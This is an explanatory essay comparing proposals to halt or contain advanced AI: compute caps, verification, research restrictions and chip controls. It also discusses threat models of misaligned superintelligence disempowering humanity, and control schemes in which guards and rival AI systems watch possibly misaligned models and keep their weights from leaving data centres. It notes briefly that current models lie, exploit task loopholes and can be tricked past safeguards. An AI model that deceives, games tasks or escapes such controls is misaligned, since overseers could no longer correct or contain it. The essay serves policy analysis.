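# What Proposals to Halt or Contain Advanced AI Assume About the Threat

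## What the proposals try to prevent, and how to find what they assume

Proposals to halt or contain advanced artificial intelligence are plans to stop people from building AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, or to help people survive if someone tries to build them. Researchers and advocacy groups have published many since 2023. Most focus mainly on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some also cover weaker systems that could help someone make a biological weapon or bring down a power grid.

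The proposals range in severity from a treaty that would ban large training runs everywhere, possibly for decades, to a programme that restricts very little and concentrates on building defences. Much of this difference comes from what their authors believe about the danger. A threat assumption is a belief about the danger that must be true for a proposal to be enough, or for a milder one to fall short. Authors state some of their threat assumptions and leave readers to work out the others.

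### Training, compute and chips

Developers train an AI model by having a computer adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on a huge stock of examples. They usually then adjust the model further in post-training, which makes the raw model useful and can add abilities. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

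All of this takes compute, the processing that AI chips do. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used to train the top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. This pattern is empirical and could break, but it explains why so many plans use training compute as a proxy for danger.

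Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert a stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. An H100 performs very roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. Ignoring the considerable time chips spend waiting for data, a thousand H100s would take about four months to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, and one would reach $10^{21}$ FLOP in under two weeks. Proposals discussed below use both totals as limits.

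A limit in FLOP also becomes outdated, because better methods and data raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute produces. If new methods halve the compute that a given ability requires, a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP permits abilities that used to require twice that much. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore propose that an expert panel regularly revise the cap, using broad tests of capability to measure how much efficiency has improved.

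Chips are still the usual point of control because the other ingredients of AI are harder to control. A training method, for example, can be sent in an email. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, borrow a phrase from earlier work to call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find large data centres, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and both can count them. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, Berkeley professors who co-wrote an October 2026 proposal for a ten-year pause, told Nautilus that one Dutch company makes every extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints advanced chips, and that one German company makes its high-precision mirrors. Fithian estimated that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months, which would be hard to pass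 off as some other activity. But the case for policing chips depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs, and this outsider's estimate covers only a frontier model.

### The feared outcomes

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sorts the catastrophes into four kinds. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended disempower humanity, perhaps causing its extinction. The second is misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for instance by engineering a virus. The third is one state or company gaining dominance that nobody can later undo. The fourth is war between great powers over AI, which could start before superintelligence exists if one side attacks to stop the other from getting ahead.

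Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. They rate four possible futures by how much of each risk they carry:

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting dominance or lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated global halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US government project racing for superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
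| Private development under light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| States threatening to sabotage one another's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings come from two researchers who openly favour the halt, so they are weak evidence about the futures. But they show how much the ranking depends on which threat one worries about. By these ratings, someone worried only about terrorists would find three of the four futures equally good, including a US monopoly. The halt rates better than the other three only on loss of control and war.

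### Five families of proposals

The published plans fall into five families:

- A treaty that halts progress toward superintelligence, such as MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict both large training runs and the research that makes smaller runs dangerous.
- A slowdown or pause of limited length would hold back frontier training for a set time, or until some test of safety is met, so that safety work can catch up.
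- One authorised international developer would do the most advanced work in a joint laboratory while states forbid everyone else to attempt it.
- Deterrence by threat of sabotage, which its proponents call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), relies on states holding back because rivals would wreck any bid for AI dominance.
- Building defences instead of restricting AI is the approach of d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's programme of speeding up defensive and decentralising technology ahead of offensive technology.

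### Four matters of fact

These families of proposals rest on different assumptions about how much compute a dangerous system needs, how many actors could build one, what those actors intend, and how fast AI progresses.

Where inspectors have to look depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs. If it needs 100,000 chips for months, they can watch a few very large data centres, but if it needs only a rack of chips in an office, they have to watch offices too. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) permits inference on existing systems on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Under the same regime, once someone had built a catastrophically dangerous system, monitoring would also have to cover inference, down to any small cluster able to run that system.

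The choice of policy depends on whether there are actors to bargain with. Two capable states can strike a deal or settle into a standoff, but among fifty capable groups somebody will refuse, so policy has to stop the means from spreading or prepare for their use. The distance between actors also matters. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that pauses alone has about twelve months before the next developer overtakes it. That figure barely changes when the takeoff, the period of rapid AI progress, lasts 36 months instead of 18. The result is largely a product of the set-up, which fixes the follower's lag at six months and its catch-up time at twelve, but it illustrates why a lone pause depends on the developers behind the leader.

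Intent includes both what the builders want and what goals their system has. A well-meaning developer with good security is part of the answer to malicious users, but may be as dangerous as anyone if the threat is misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Barnett and Scher consider a Chinese superintelligence about as bad as an American one because they think either would probably be misaligned.

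Whether countries can respond when another breaks an agreement depends on how quickly the violator can gain a decisive advantage. If that takes two years, the others can detect the attempt and respond, but if it takes two months, the restraints have to be in place beforehand. Barnett and Scher apply this to sabotage, where states must be able to detect and disrupt a rival's project before the rival gains that advantage.

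### Two questions, tried on the 2023 pause letter

Two questions help identify a plan's assumptions about the threat, whether or not they are stated. The first is what must be true for the measure to be enough, which tends to reveal optimistic assumptions. The second is what must be true for a milder measure to fail, which tends to reveal pessimistic ones. For example, a cap on training compute is enough only if dangerous systems need a lot of compute. The case for a cap over a milder measure may

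assume that safety tests on finished models would miss the danger.

The best-known early proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI development could continue.

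For the pause to be enough, several assumptions had to be true. On compute, the danger had to lie in models beyond GPT-4, so that existing models and further work on them were tolerable. The signatories more or less stated this when they called for a step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". They gave no threshold in FLOP, but nobody can measure a model's power before training it, so in practice the pause would have needed one. On actors, the laboratories able to pass GPT-4 had to be few enough to find and include, and their leaders had to be willing to stop if the others did. This last assumption, about intent, is inferred from the letter, which describes a race but no malicious actor. On speed, six months or a little more had to be enough to produce protocols for systems that, according to the letter, not even their creators could understand.

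Verification was the weak point in the pause's design. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how verification would work. The pause depended on tools that the signatories said policymakers and developers still had to create, including the tracking of large pools of computing power.

OpenAI had already suggested a milder measure, writing that independent review before training, and a limit on the growth of compute, might become important "at some point". This measure would fail only if that point had arrived and competition was strong enough to stop laboratories from writing adequate protocols while they continued training. The signatories asserted both conditions, but neither was easy to check in March 2023.

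Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, saw the six-month pause itself as the milder measure. Writing in TIME a week later, he called it better than nothing but declined to sign the letter because it asked for "too little". He expected the pause to fail because he thought the main danger would begin with smarter-than-human systems, and nobody could calculate the critical thresholds in advance. He and the signatories agreed that laboratories should stop, but they disagreed about how hard the safety problem was and therefore how long it would take to solve. That disagreement was about the threat and had little to do with politics.

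No general pause followed, and developers trained models well beyond GPT-4. This is evidence about whether the laboratories would stop voluntarily, but we still don't know whether six months of joint work would have produced useful protocols, because nobody tried it.

### Earlier comparisons

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a MIRI workshop paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (July 2025), is the most detailed comparison of halt plans so far. Its starting point is that authorities might need to be able to restrict training, inference or post-training. Which of these matters depends on the state of the world. If dangerous systems already exist, for instance, rules about training come too late and governments have to control inference.

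They then listed 35 technical interventions, from tracking chip shipments to protecting whistleblowers, and graded the readiness of each. They judged that 15, including counting chips as they leave the factory, face no technological hurdle. Another 12 need significant work, and the remaining 8, including secure hardware that reports a chip's location, lack even a working prototype.

They compared five plans against this list. Three came from other authors: *A Narrow Path*, which would prevent superintelligence for two decades; *Keep the Future Human*, which would enforce compute limits through hardware; and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the source of MAIM. The other two were new. In the "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after substantial harm and then impose global compute monitoring. The "Chip Production Moratorium" would stop production of new AI chips. They found that all five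 need substantial control over compute, and that most rely on some intervention that is not ready.

Barnett and colleagues call their assessments preliminary, and the outside authors have not necessarily endorsed them. The grades for those three plans rest partly on what the MIRI team thinks each plan implicitly relies on, so another reader could grade them differently. More importantly, the paper compares what the plans require but seldom what they assume about the threat. A government could adopt every intervention on the list and still fail if a dangerous system turned out to need very little compute. Some assumptions do appear. The chip moratorium makes sense only if the hardware for dangerous AI "may not yet have been built", and its value falls with every year of delay. The wake-up plan exempts home computers unless advanced models have already spread or efficiency gains have made the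 compute requirement very low. None of the five plans puts defence first, which is fair in a paper about halting AI but leaves the main rival approach untested.

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements published since 2023, comparing their risk thresholds, the rules that would apply above them, types of agreement, auditing, verification, and incentives to join. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed regulating training above $10^{21}$ FLOP, Tolga Bilge $10^{23}$, Robert Trager and colleagues $10^{24}$, and the campaign group PauseAI $10^{25}$. One H100 could reach the lowest threshold within two weeks, and the highest is ten thousand times greater. Some of the gap reflects differences in what would happen above the threshold, since Miotti and Wasil, like Bilge, also propose joint laboratories for larger runs. But a gap that size must also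 reflect different beliefs about where danger starts or how much margin to leave, and Scholefield and colleagues don't trace the thresholds to either.

The review also leaves out systemic risks such as unemployment and inequality. In a post about the review, the Existential Risk Observatory, the organisation behind it, said it also omits the geopolitical risks of a superintelligence that obeys its builders. The Observatory also observed that many AI alignment projects seem to rely on defence beating offence, and that little work has examined whether it would.

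An earlier comparison, *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), ranked cooperative development, a race for strategic advantage and a global moratorium under different assumptions about how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. The ranking changed with those assumptions, and cooperative development did best when alignment was easy and transformative AI was far off. How much compute a dangerous system needs was not a main variable, although any moratorium that works by controlling chips depends on it.

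## A treaty that halts progress toward superintelligence

The simplest treaty for halting progress toward superintelligence would cap everyone's training compute. Miotti (2023) drafted one in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States would ban developing, possessing or using any system above $10^{24}$ FLOP, including military systems. They would regulate systems above $10^{21}$ FLOP, requiring developers to show safeguards such as information security and outside audits. Read literally, the ban on possession would have covered GPT-4, which was already in use. MIRI's *Summary* of its own later proposal lists GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

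Miotti knew that better methods would make these numbers outdated, so his treaty has states meet at least once a year to review the limits, which he expected them to lower. But the treaty does nothing to stop methods from improving, so states would have to keep lowering the limits until they covered hardware that ordinary people own.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote it as a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. They keep the ban at $10^{24}$ FLOP and also restrict research, so that the limit can hold for decades.

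### Why halt with no end date

The MIRI team argue that because developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, nobody can open the finished model and edit in a particular goal. They point out that developers still fail at problems much easier than controlling a superintelligence. Users can trick today's models into giving answers the developers tried to block, and the models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. The team expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

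Nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, so a plan to continue for now and pause at the right moment depends on a warning that may not come. Waiting also makes a later halt harder, because once such a model exists, governments have to control inference as well as training.

The halt has no end date because nobody knows how long the safety problem will take to solve. The team accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they argue that it might not be enough and that leaders can always end a long halt early. They suggest ending it once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years, experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse exist. A common counter-proposal is a short pause in which AI systems do the alignment research. The team doubt this would work because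 the early systems may be misaligned or too weak to solve the problem, and building stronger ones brings back the original danger.

They consider even a 10% chance of extinction enough to justify these measures. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents put it lower, and a survey of opinion does not measure the risk itself. Still, the argument requires only that there be a credible risk of roughly that size and that nothing less drastic would remove it.

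### The limits on training

The agreement sorts training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Report beforehand, approval by inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP, including any further training of older models | Banned |

Before a training run in the middle band, the developer submits the training code and gives inspectors supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Officials can ask for copies of the model partway through and stop the run if the model shows worrying abilities. They can also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

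The limit on post-training matters most for models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed $10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute, and anyone can download many of them. Governments could not recall the downloadable ones, but they could try to stop people from greatly improving them.

MIRI explained the numbers in a separate post. The team limit compute because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. However, nobody can calculate how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous. Researchers can use scaling laws, which are based on small experiments, to predict how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they can't reliably infer from that accuracy whether the model will be able to do things like AI research. Scaling laws also assume fixed methods and data, and both are improving quickly.

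The team picked a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, which looked safe and left a margin. This is below the compute used for several strong models of 2025: about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, $4 \times 10^{24}$ for DeepSeek-R1 and $5 \times 10^{24}$ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The team did not consider even the much larger frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense. But they expected any agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, and by then better methods would make a $10^{24}$ FLOP model more capable. They also thought it plausible that AI could carry out frontier AI research on its own within a couple of years. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists.

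Readers of the post challenged the limit from both sides. One noted that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at $10^{25}$ FLOP and that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at $10^{26}$, so MIRI would ban training that falls below both thresholds. Another thought that $10^{20}$ FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100, might be enough for a superintelligence, and that no plan should depend on enforcing a limit so low. If that reader is right, the agreement would fail however well the inspectors work. MIRI admits that the world would be "taking a gamble" that nobody could train a superintelligence with $10^{24}$ FLOP using the methods and data available when the agreement began, and that secret research after that date would not bring the requirement down to $10^{22}$.

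### Finding and watching the chips

People could evade these limits by training in secret, so the agreement requires anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) to keep them at a declared and monitored site. MIRI compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The threshold follows from the training limits. On slightly optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week, so a group outside the monitored sites could still run small experiments. Reaching $10^{24}$ FLOP and breaking the ban would take the same chips two years.

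States would have 120 days to find their existing chips, list them and move them into declared sites. They could order owners to report their chips, check the reports against manufacturers' and distributors' sales records, and send police to investigate suspected hoards. Foreign intelligence agencies would look for chips a government had missed or hidden, using satellite images, data on power consumption and reports from whistleblowers. Member states would offer these whistleblowers asylum. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward.

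The MIRI team argue that old chips are worth searching for even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips stay hidden, whatever their share of the world's total. They also think voluntary registration would fail, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some.

Inspectors at the declared sites would have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slower cables can leave a data centre able to run models but not to train large ones. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun declared jobs to check the owner's account. If they could not verify what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

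The team think that investigators can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". At the speed the team assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the legal limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in twelve days and reach about $3 \times 10^{25}$, thirty times the limit, in a year. The plan is therefore enough only if investigators can find clusters of that size or if a run at thirty times the limit would be harmless. This assumption is an inference, since the team do not compare their detection estimates with their compute figures.

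### Restricting research

The team call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a halt cannot work without them, because better methods would make a limit on compute alone less and less effective. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today would take $10^{22}$ in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could then produce it in a week. Eventually, home computers would be powerful enough. The team doubt that governments could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

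Progress can also come in jumps. According to a study cited in the proposal, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute requirement about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Governments could see a steady decline coming and lower the limits in time, but a jump might give them no warning. A wholly different approach to AI might need so little compute that controls on chips would have little effect.

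The agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training with scattered chips outside monitored sites, on better AI chips, and on better ways to make them. More efficient chips use less power, which makes a data centre easier to hide. States would ban some of this research, including funding, teaching or publishing it, and monitor the rest. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

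The team think governments can enforce this because so few people do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model. Governments could interview such people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in former AI companies. They could also help these staff find other jobs, as the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did for Soviet nuclear researchers.

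The United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, even when private citizens produce it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. Nuclear secrecy began with a government programme, whereas knowledge of how to build AI is already spread across private companies and universities.

These small numbers apply to frontier work as companies do it now. The team also count about 70,000 attendees at top AI conferences and millions or tens of millions of people with basic technical knowledge of AI. Most of them want legal jobs, and the rest would lose their funding and journals under a ban, so the law would slow even people nobody monitors. But the team accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. The research controls are therefore weakest against the discoveries that would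 most undermine the limits on chips.

### Who decides, and what happens to violators

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately, but after 30 days the change would need the council's approval. A state that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could also request a challenge inspection, which would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours.

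A challenge inspection needs consensus on the council, so either country could block one on its own territory. As a safeguard, the team proposes that both keep running their own intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body learns. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has the same limits on training and chips but a different council. That council has fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and can approve an inspection by simple majority. This removes the veto, but the two leading AI powers would have to obey a body that can outvote them.

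States would normally begin by responding to a violator with trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, the agreement would allow "Protective Actions": cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips or, as a last resort, military strikes on its hardware. Any member with credible evidence could act against members or non-members. The acting member would have to limit harm to civilians, announce what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

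A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build a superintelligence. The team state this threat explicitly, which most treaties don't do, because they think a clear threat deters better.

### What the plan assumes

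The team state most of their threat assumptions in a section of the paper titled "Why this plan in particular?", which answers objections. The most important is that anyone who builds a superintelligence threatens everyone, however good their intentions, because nobody knows how to align one. The draft treaty therefore treats unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence, whatever the developer actually wanted. The team also reject licensing for careful companies, because regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence either. If alignment turned out to be fairly easy, licensing might be enough and the case for a total halt would be much weaker.

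They also state that capability must continue to depend on large amounts of compute, and they acknowledge the worry that the plan relies too heavily on this. They judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. The agreement lets people keep running those models, so if the models could do serious AI research, a permitted data centre could be used as a research laboratory.

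Another stated assumption is that governments can restrict research because few people can do it. This depends on an inferred assumption that the researchers to be watched are human. Once AI systems can do the work, the number of skilled people no longer shows how much research is possible.

The team say the United States and China together could bring in other countries or suppress their AI projects. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. Other countries would join partly to get chips, which the agreement denies to outsiders, and partly under pressure.

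The treaty works only if the two leading countries continue to want the halt, which is again an inferred assumption. Together they could coerce almost anyone else, but enforcing the treaty against either of them would mean a confrontation between nuclear powers. The risk is greatest if one government comes to believe it could control a superintelligence, because it would then see the treaty as an obstacle to winning.

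The team also state that defensive technology would not be enough, because some attacks may be far cheaper than the defences against them.

### The breakout objection

The agreement leaves data centres running, so a government could seize one and start training. At the speed the team assume, a site with 100,000 H100s would pass $10^{24}$ FLOP in about three hours. Nobody knows how much more training superintelligence would require, but the government would already have the hardware. The team estimate that if states had dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would make it much easier for others to intervene.

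The team reply that strong verification, backed by the will to enforce, should stop a rogue state even with the chips in place. They do not think a longer warning is clearly worth losing all the other uses of AI chips. The draft does provide some protection by concentrating chips in known places, where they are easier to watch and disable, and by allowing the council to cap yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling. The team also mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

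Their reply is reasonable if the violator is a weaker state acting against both leaders. It is less convincing if the violator is one of the two, or if the remaining work takes only weeks, because governments could then be too late even if inspectors detected the breakout at once. The switches would help in both cases, so leaving them out is a weakness of the draft.

### Timing and political will

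The team believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it when it was published. Delay weakens it because methods improve, chips spread and governments gain more reason to build secret facilities. The team concede that a new approach to AI could make the agreement ineffective, and they saw early signs of one in OpenAI's o-series models, which become more capable by using more compute at inference.

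The MIRI team also admits that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. It sketches one possible route in stages, starting with a joint declaration and limited information sharing, then advance notice of large training runs, and only later binding limits. It adds that the political will for a policy is often missing until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it. That is fair as history, but a gradual approach takes time, and by the team's own account the plan gets weaker as time passes.

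Some politicians have since taken up the idea. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence and seek an international agreement. In the United States, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These calls come from individual legislators, but an agreement would need the governments of both leading powers.

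In June 2026, Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that a ban can still be enforced, though perhaps only for a few more years, because the chip supply chain is narrow. In September, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower progress, Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that simply slowing down would not reduce the danger.

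## Slowdowns and pauses of limited length

Miotti's objection to merely slowing down applies to three proposals from the second half of 2026, each of which would stop or slow AI development for a time and then let it resume. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, wants the United States and China to take joint control of nearly all AI chips and delay superintelligence until about 2040. A group of academics wants factories to switch to chips that can't practically train new models, which would stop frontier training for about ten years. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep training under shared limits on how fast or how far it goes.

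### Plan A: a joint slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a year-by-year scenario in which governments carry out the group's Plan A. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in. Scott Alexander explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He helped write the scenario but is not a listed author, and the opinions in his post are his own.

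The two governments strike a deal in the late 2020s, after several alarming incidents convince Washington that it has lost control of events. They tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and they trace the chips that already exist. Each country then puts its old and new chips in data centres that the other's auditors can inspect. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to prepare.

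Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models in these data centres, but the models must stay under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. Researchers must publish their ideas. Progress comes mostly from adding chips, because the governments try to hold back improvements in methods.

The ceiling on AI capability stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. Companies run enormous numbers of these systems, including billions of copies that work on alignment.

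Alexander's case for safety at this stage depends on control, which means keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. The data centres would have such narrow connections to the outside world that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. AI systems from rival companies and countries would watch one another and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Researchers would also deliberately build some misaligned systems, under tight security, to learn what they could do. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the ceiling is set below that level.

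In the scenario, development resumes around 2040, once researchers are very confident that their systems are aligned. Alexander writes that it resumes then for the sake of the story, and that if the aligned systems advised waiting until 2100, people should wait.

### Cheating on Plan A

Each government assumes that the other will hide as many chips as it can. The forecasters estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, most of them through the city-sized power demand of the data centres that house them and the rest through sales records. They calculate that a country training AI in secret on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

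The lawful projects would meanwhile receive all the new chips. If their stock tripled, the hidden share would fall from 1.5% to 0.5%. Public research also removes one reason to cheat, since anyone can learn the best methods openly. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast with Kokotajlo, write that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the transparent ones. It would usually produce a weaker system than the ones everybody was already using.

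This argument depends on lawful AI being stronger than hidden projects, so it works best while lawful AI is still improving. Once the limit on lawful AI stops rising, a hidden project can catch up and eventually overtake it. Forecasters estimate that a secret project would need a decade or so. Counted from a deal in the late 2020s, that period ends around 2040, roughly when the plan's pause ends. If the estimate is too long by even a few years, the plan has little margin for error.

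A country can also gain from the deal without cheating, because the deal slows its rival. China is behind, and Alexander counts this among its reasons to sign, since "an enforced tie would be in their favor". An American official could object that a government with no fear of superintelligence might sign to stop the leader, a motive that chip audits can't detect. That government could use the pause to train engineers and build power stations, and leave the agreement in a better position than it entered.

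Joint control of new chips limits what the trailing country can gain this way. It gets parity, and it would have to leave the agreement openly to get more. But the United States would still be giving up a lead, which makes sense only if its government thinks a lead in an uncontrolled race is worth little, as it does in the scenario. Kokotajlo's group assumed the United States would use good judgement and tried to make only the other countries behave realistically, so the scenario is better evidence about whether China would sign than about whether the United States would.

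### Open research and the length of the slowdown

Open research drew the sharpest criticism in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement. One commenter argued that restricting large data centres would not prevent extinction if researchers could still publish, because somebody would probably find a learning method efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. The commenter wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods, similar to the research restrictions in MIRI's treaty.

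A co-author of Plan A replied that it already includes serious efforts to slow progress in methods. Stopping researchers from talking would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks and to check a developer's case that a system is safe. Secrecy would help against small groups, but another participant pointed out that it would not stop the American and Chinese governments, the two best placed to cheat. If only their officials knew of an extremely efficient method, each government could run it on a few hidden chips without the other noticing, and the deal would no longer be stable.

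Alexander gives several reasons for not stretching the slowdown much further. Agreements collapse. Russia and the United States let their last nuclear arms treaty expire in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years by his count. The hidden 1.5% of chips comes closer to being dangerous each year. Better chips and methods will eventually let people train a dangerous system on a university laboratory's hardware, and then inspectors could not verify anything. He also thinks a long delay carries risks, since advanced AI might help prevent pandemics or nuclear war.

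Plan A is enough only if, until about 2040, a dangerous system requires more compute than anyone can hide. It also requires that only the United States and China matter much, which Alexander asserts when he calls including other countries a "nice gesture". The two governments may distrust each other completely, but both must prefer a supervised tie to a race. They must also reach the deal early enough to leave a year or two for building the monitoring equipment.

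Plan A's boldest assumption is that guards and rival AI systems can contain the billions of AI experts that companies would build, even though those experts may be misaligned. Kokotajlo, the plan's lead author, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Plan A puts the chance of anything like the plan happening at 5–20%. Accepting a roughly 15% risk of catastrophe makes sense only if the alternatives are worse, and Kokotajlo believes they are.

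### The hardwired pause

Plan A relies on inspectors to see what chips are doing. A working paper by more than two dozen researchers, released in October 2026, instead proposes building the restriction into the chips. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make inference-only chips, which run approved models quickly but are of no practical use for training new ones. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (2026) summarise the proposal in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper article that Mint also carried in English.

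To train a model, a chip has to calculate how each weight should change and store the new value, whereas for inference it only has to read the weights. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that only training needs. Makers could also set the chips to run only models that had passed a safety standard. Such chips would stop AI systems from training their successors, just as they would stop people from training new models.

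In the strictest version, the maker permanently fixes one model's weights in the chip's circuits. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article, describes an existing chip of this kind, the HC1, made by the Toronto startup Taalas. It contains a small language model by Meta with eight billion weights. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (pieces of text, often part of a word) per second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, but nobody had published an independent test.

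The HC1 is an encouraging example, but its model is far smaller than a frontier model. The chip can also store small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behavior, so fixed weights don't rule out all later changes. Few customers want a chip that can run only one model while developers release better models every few months. Eichengreen and his co-authors expect a pause to change this, because an approved model would stay current for years.

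### Why the supply chain makes it thinkable

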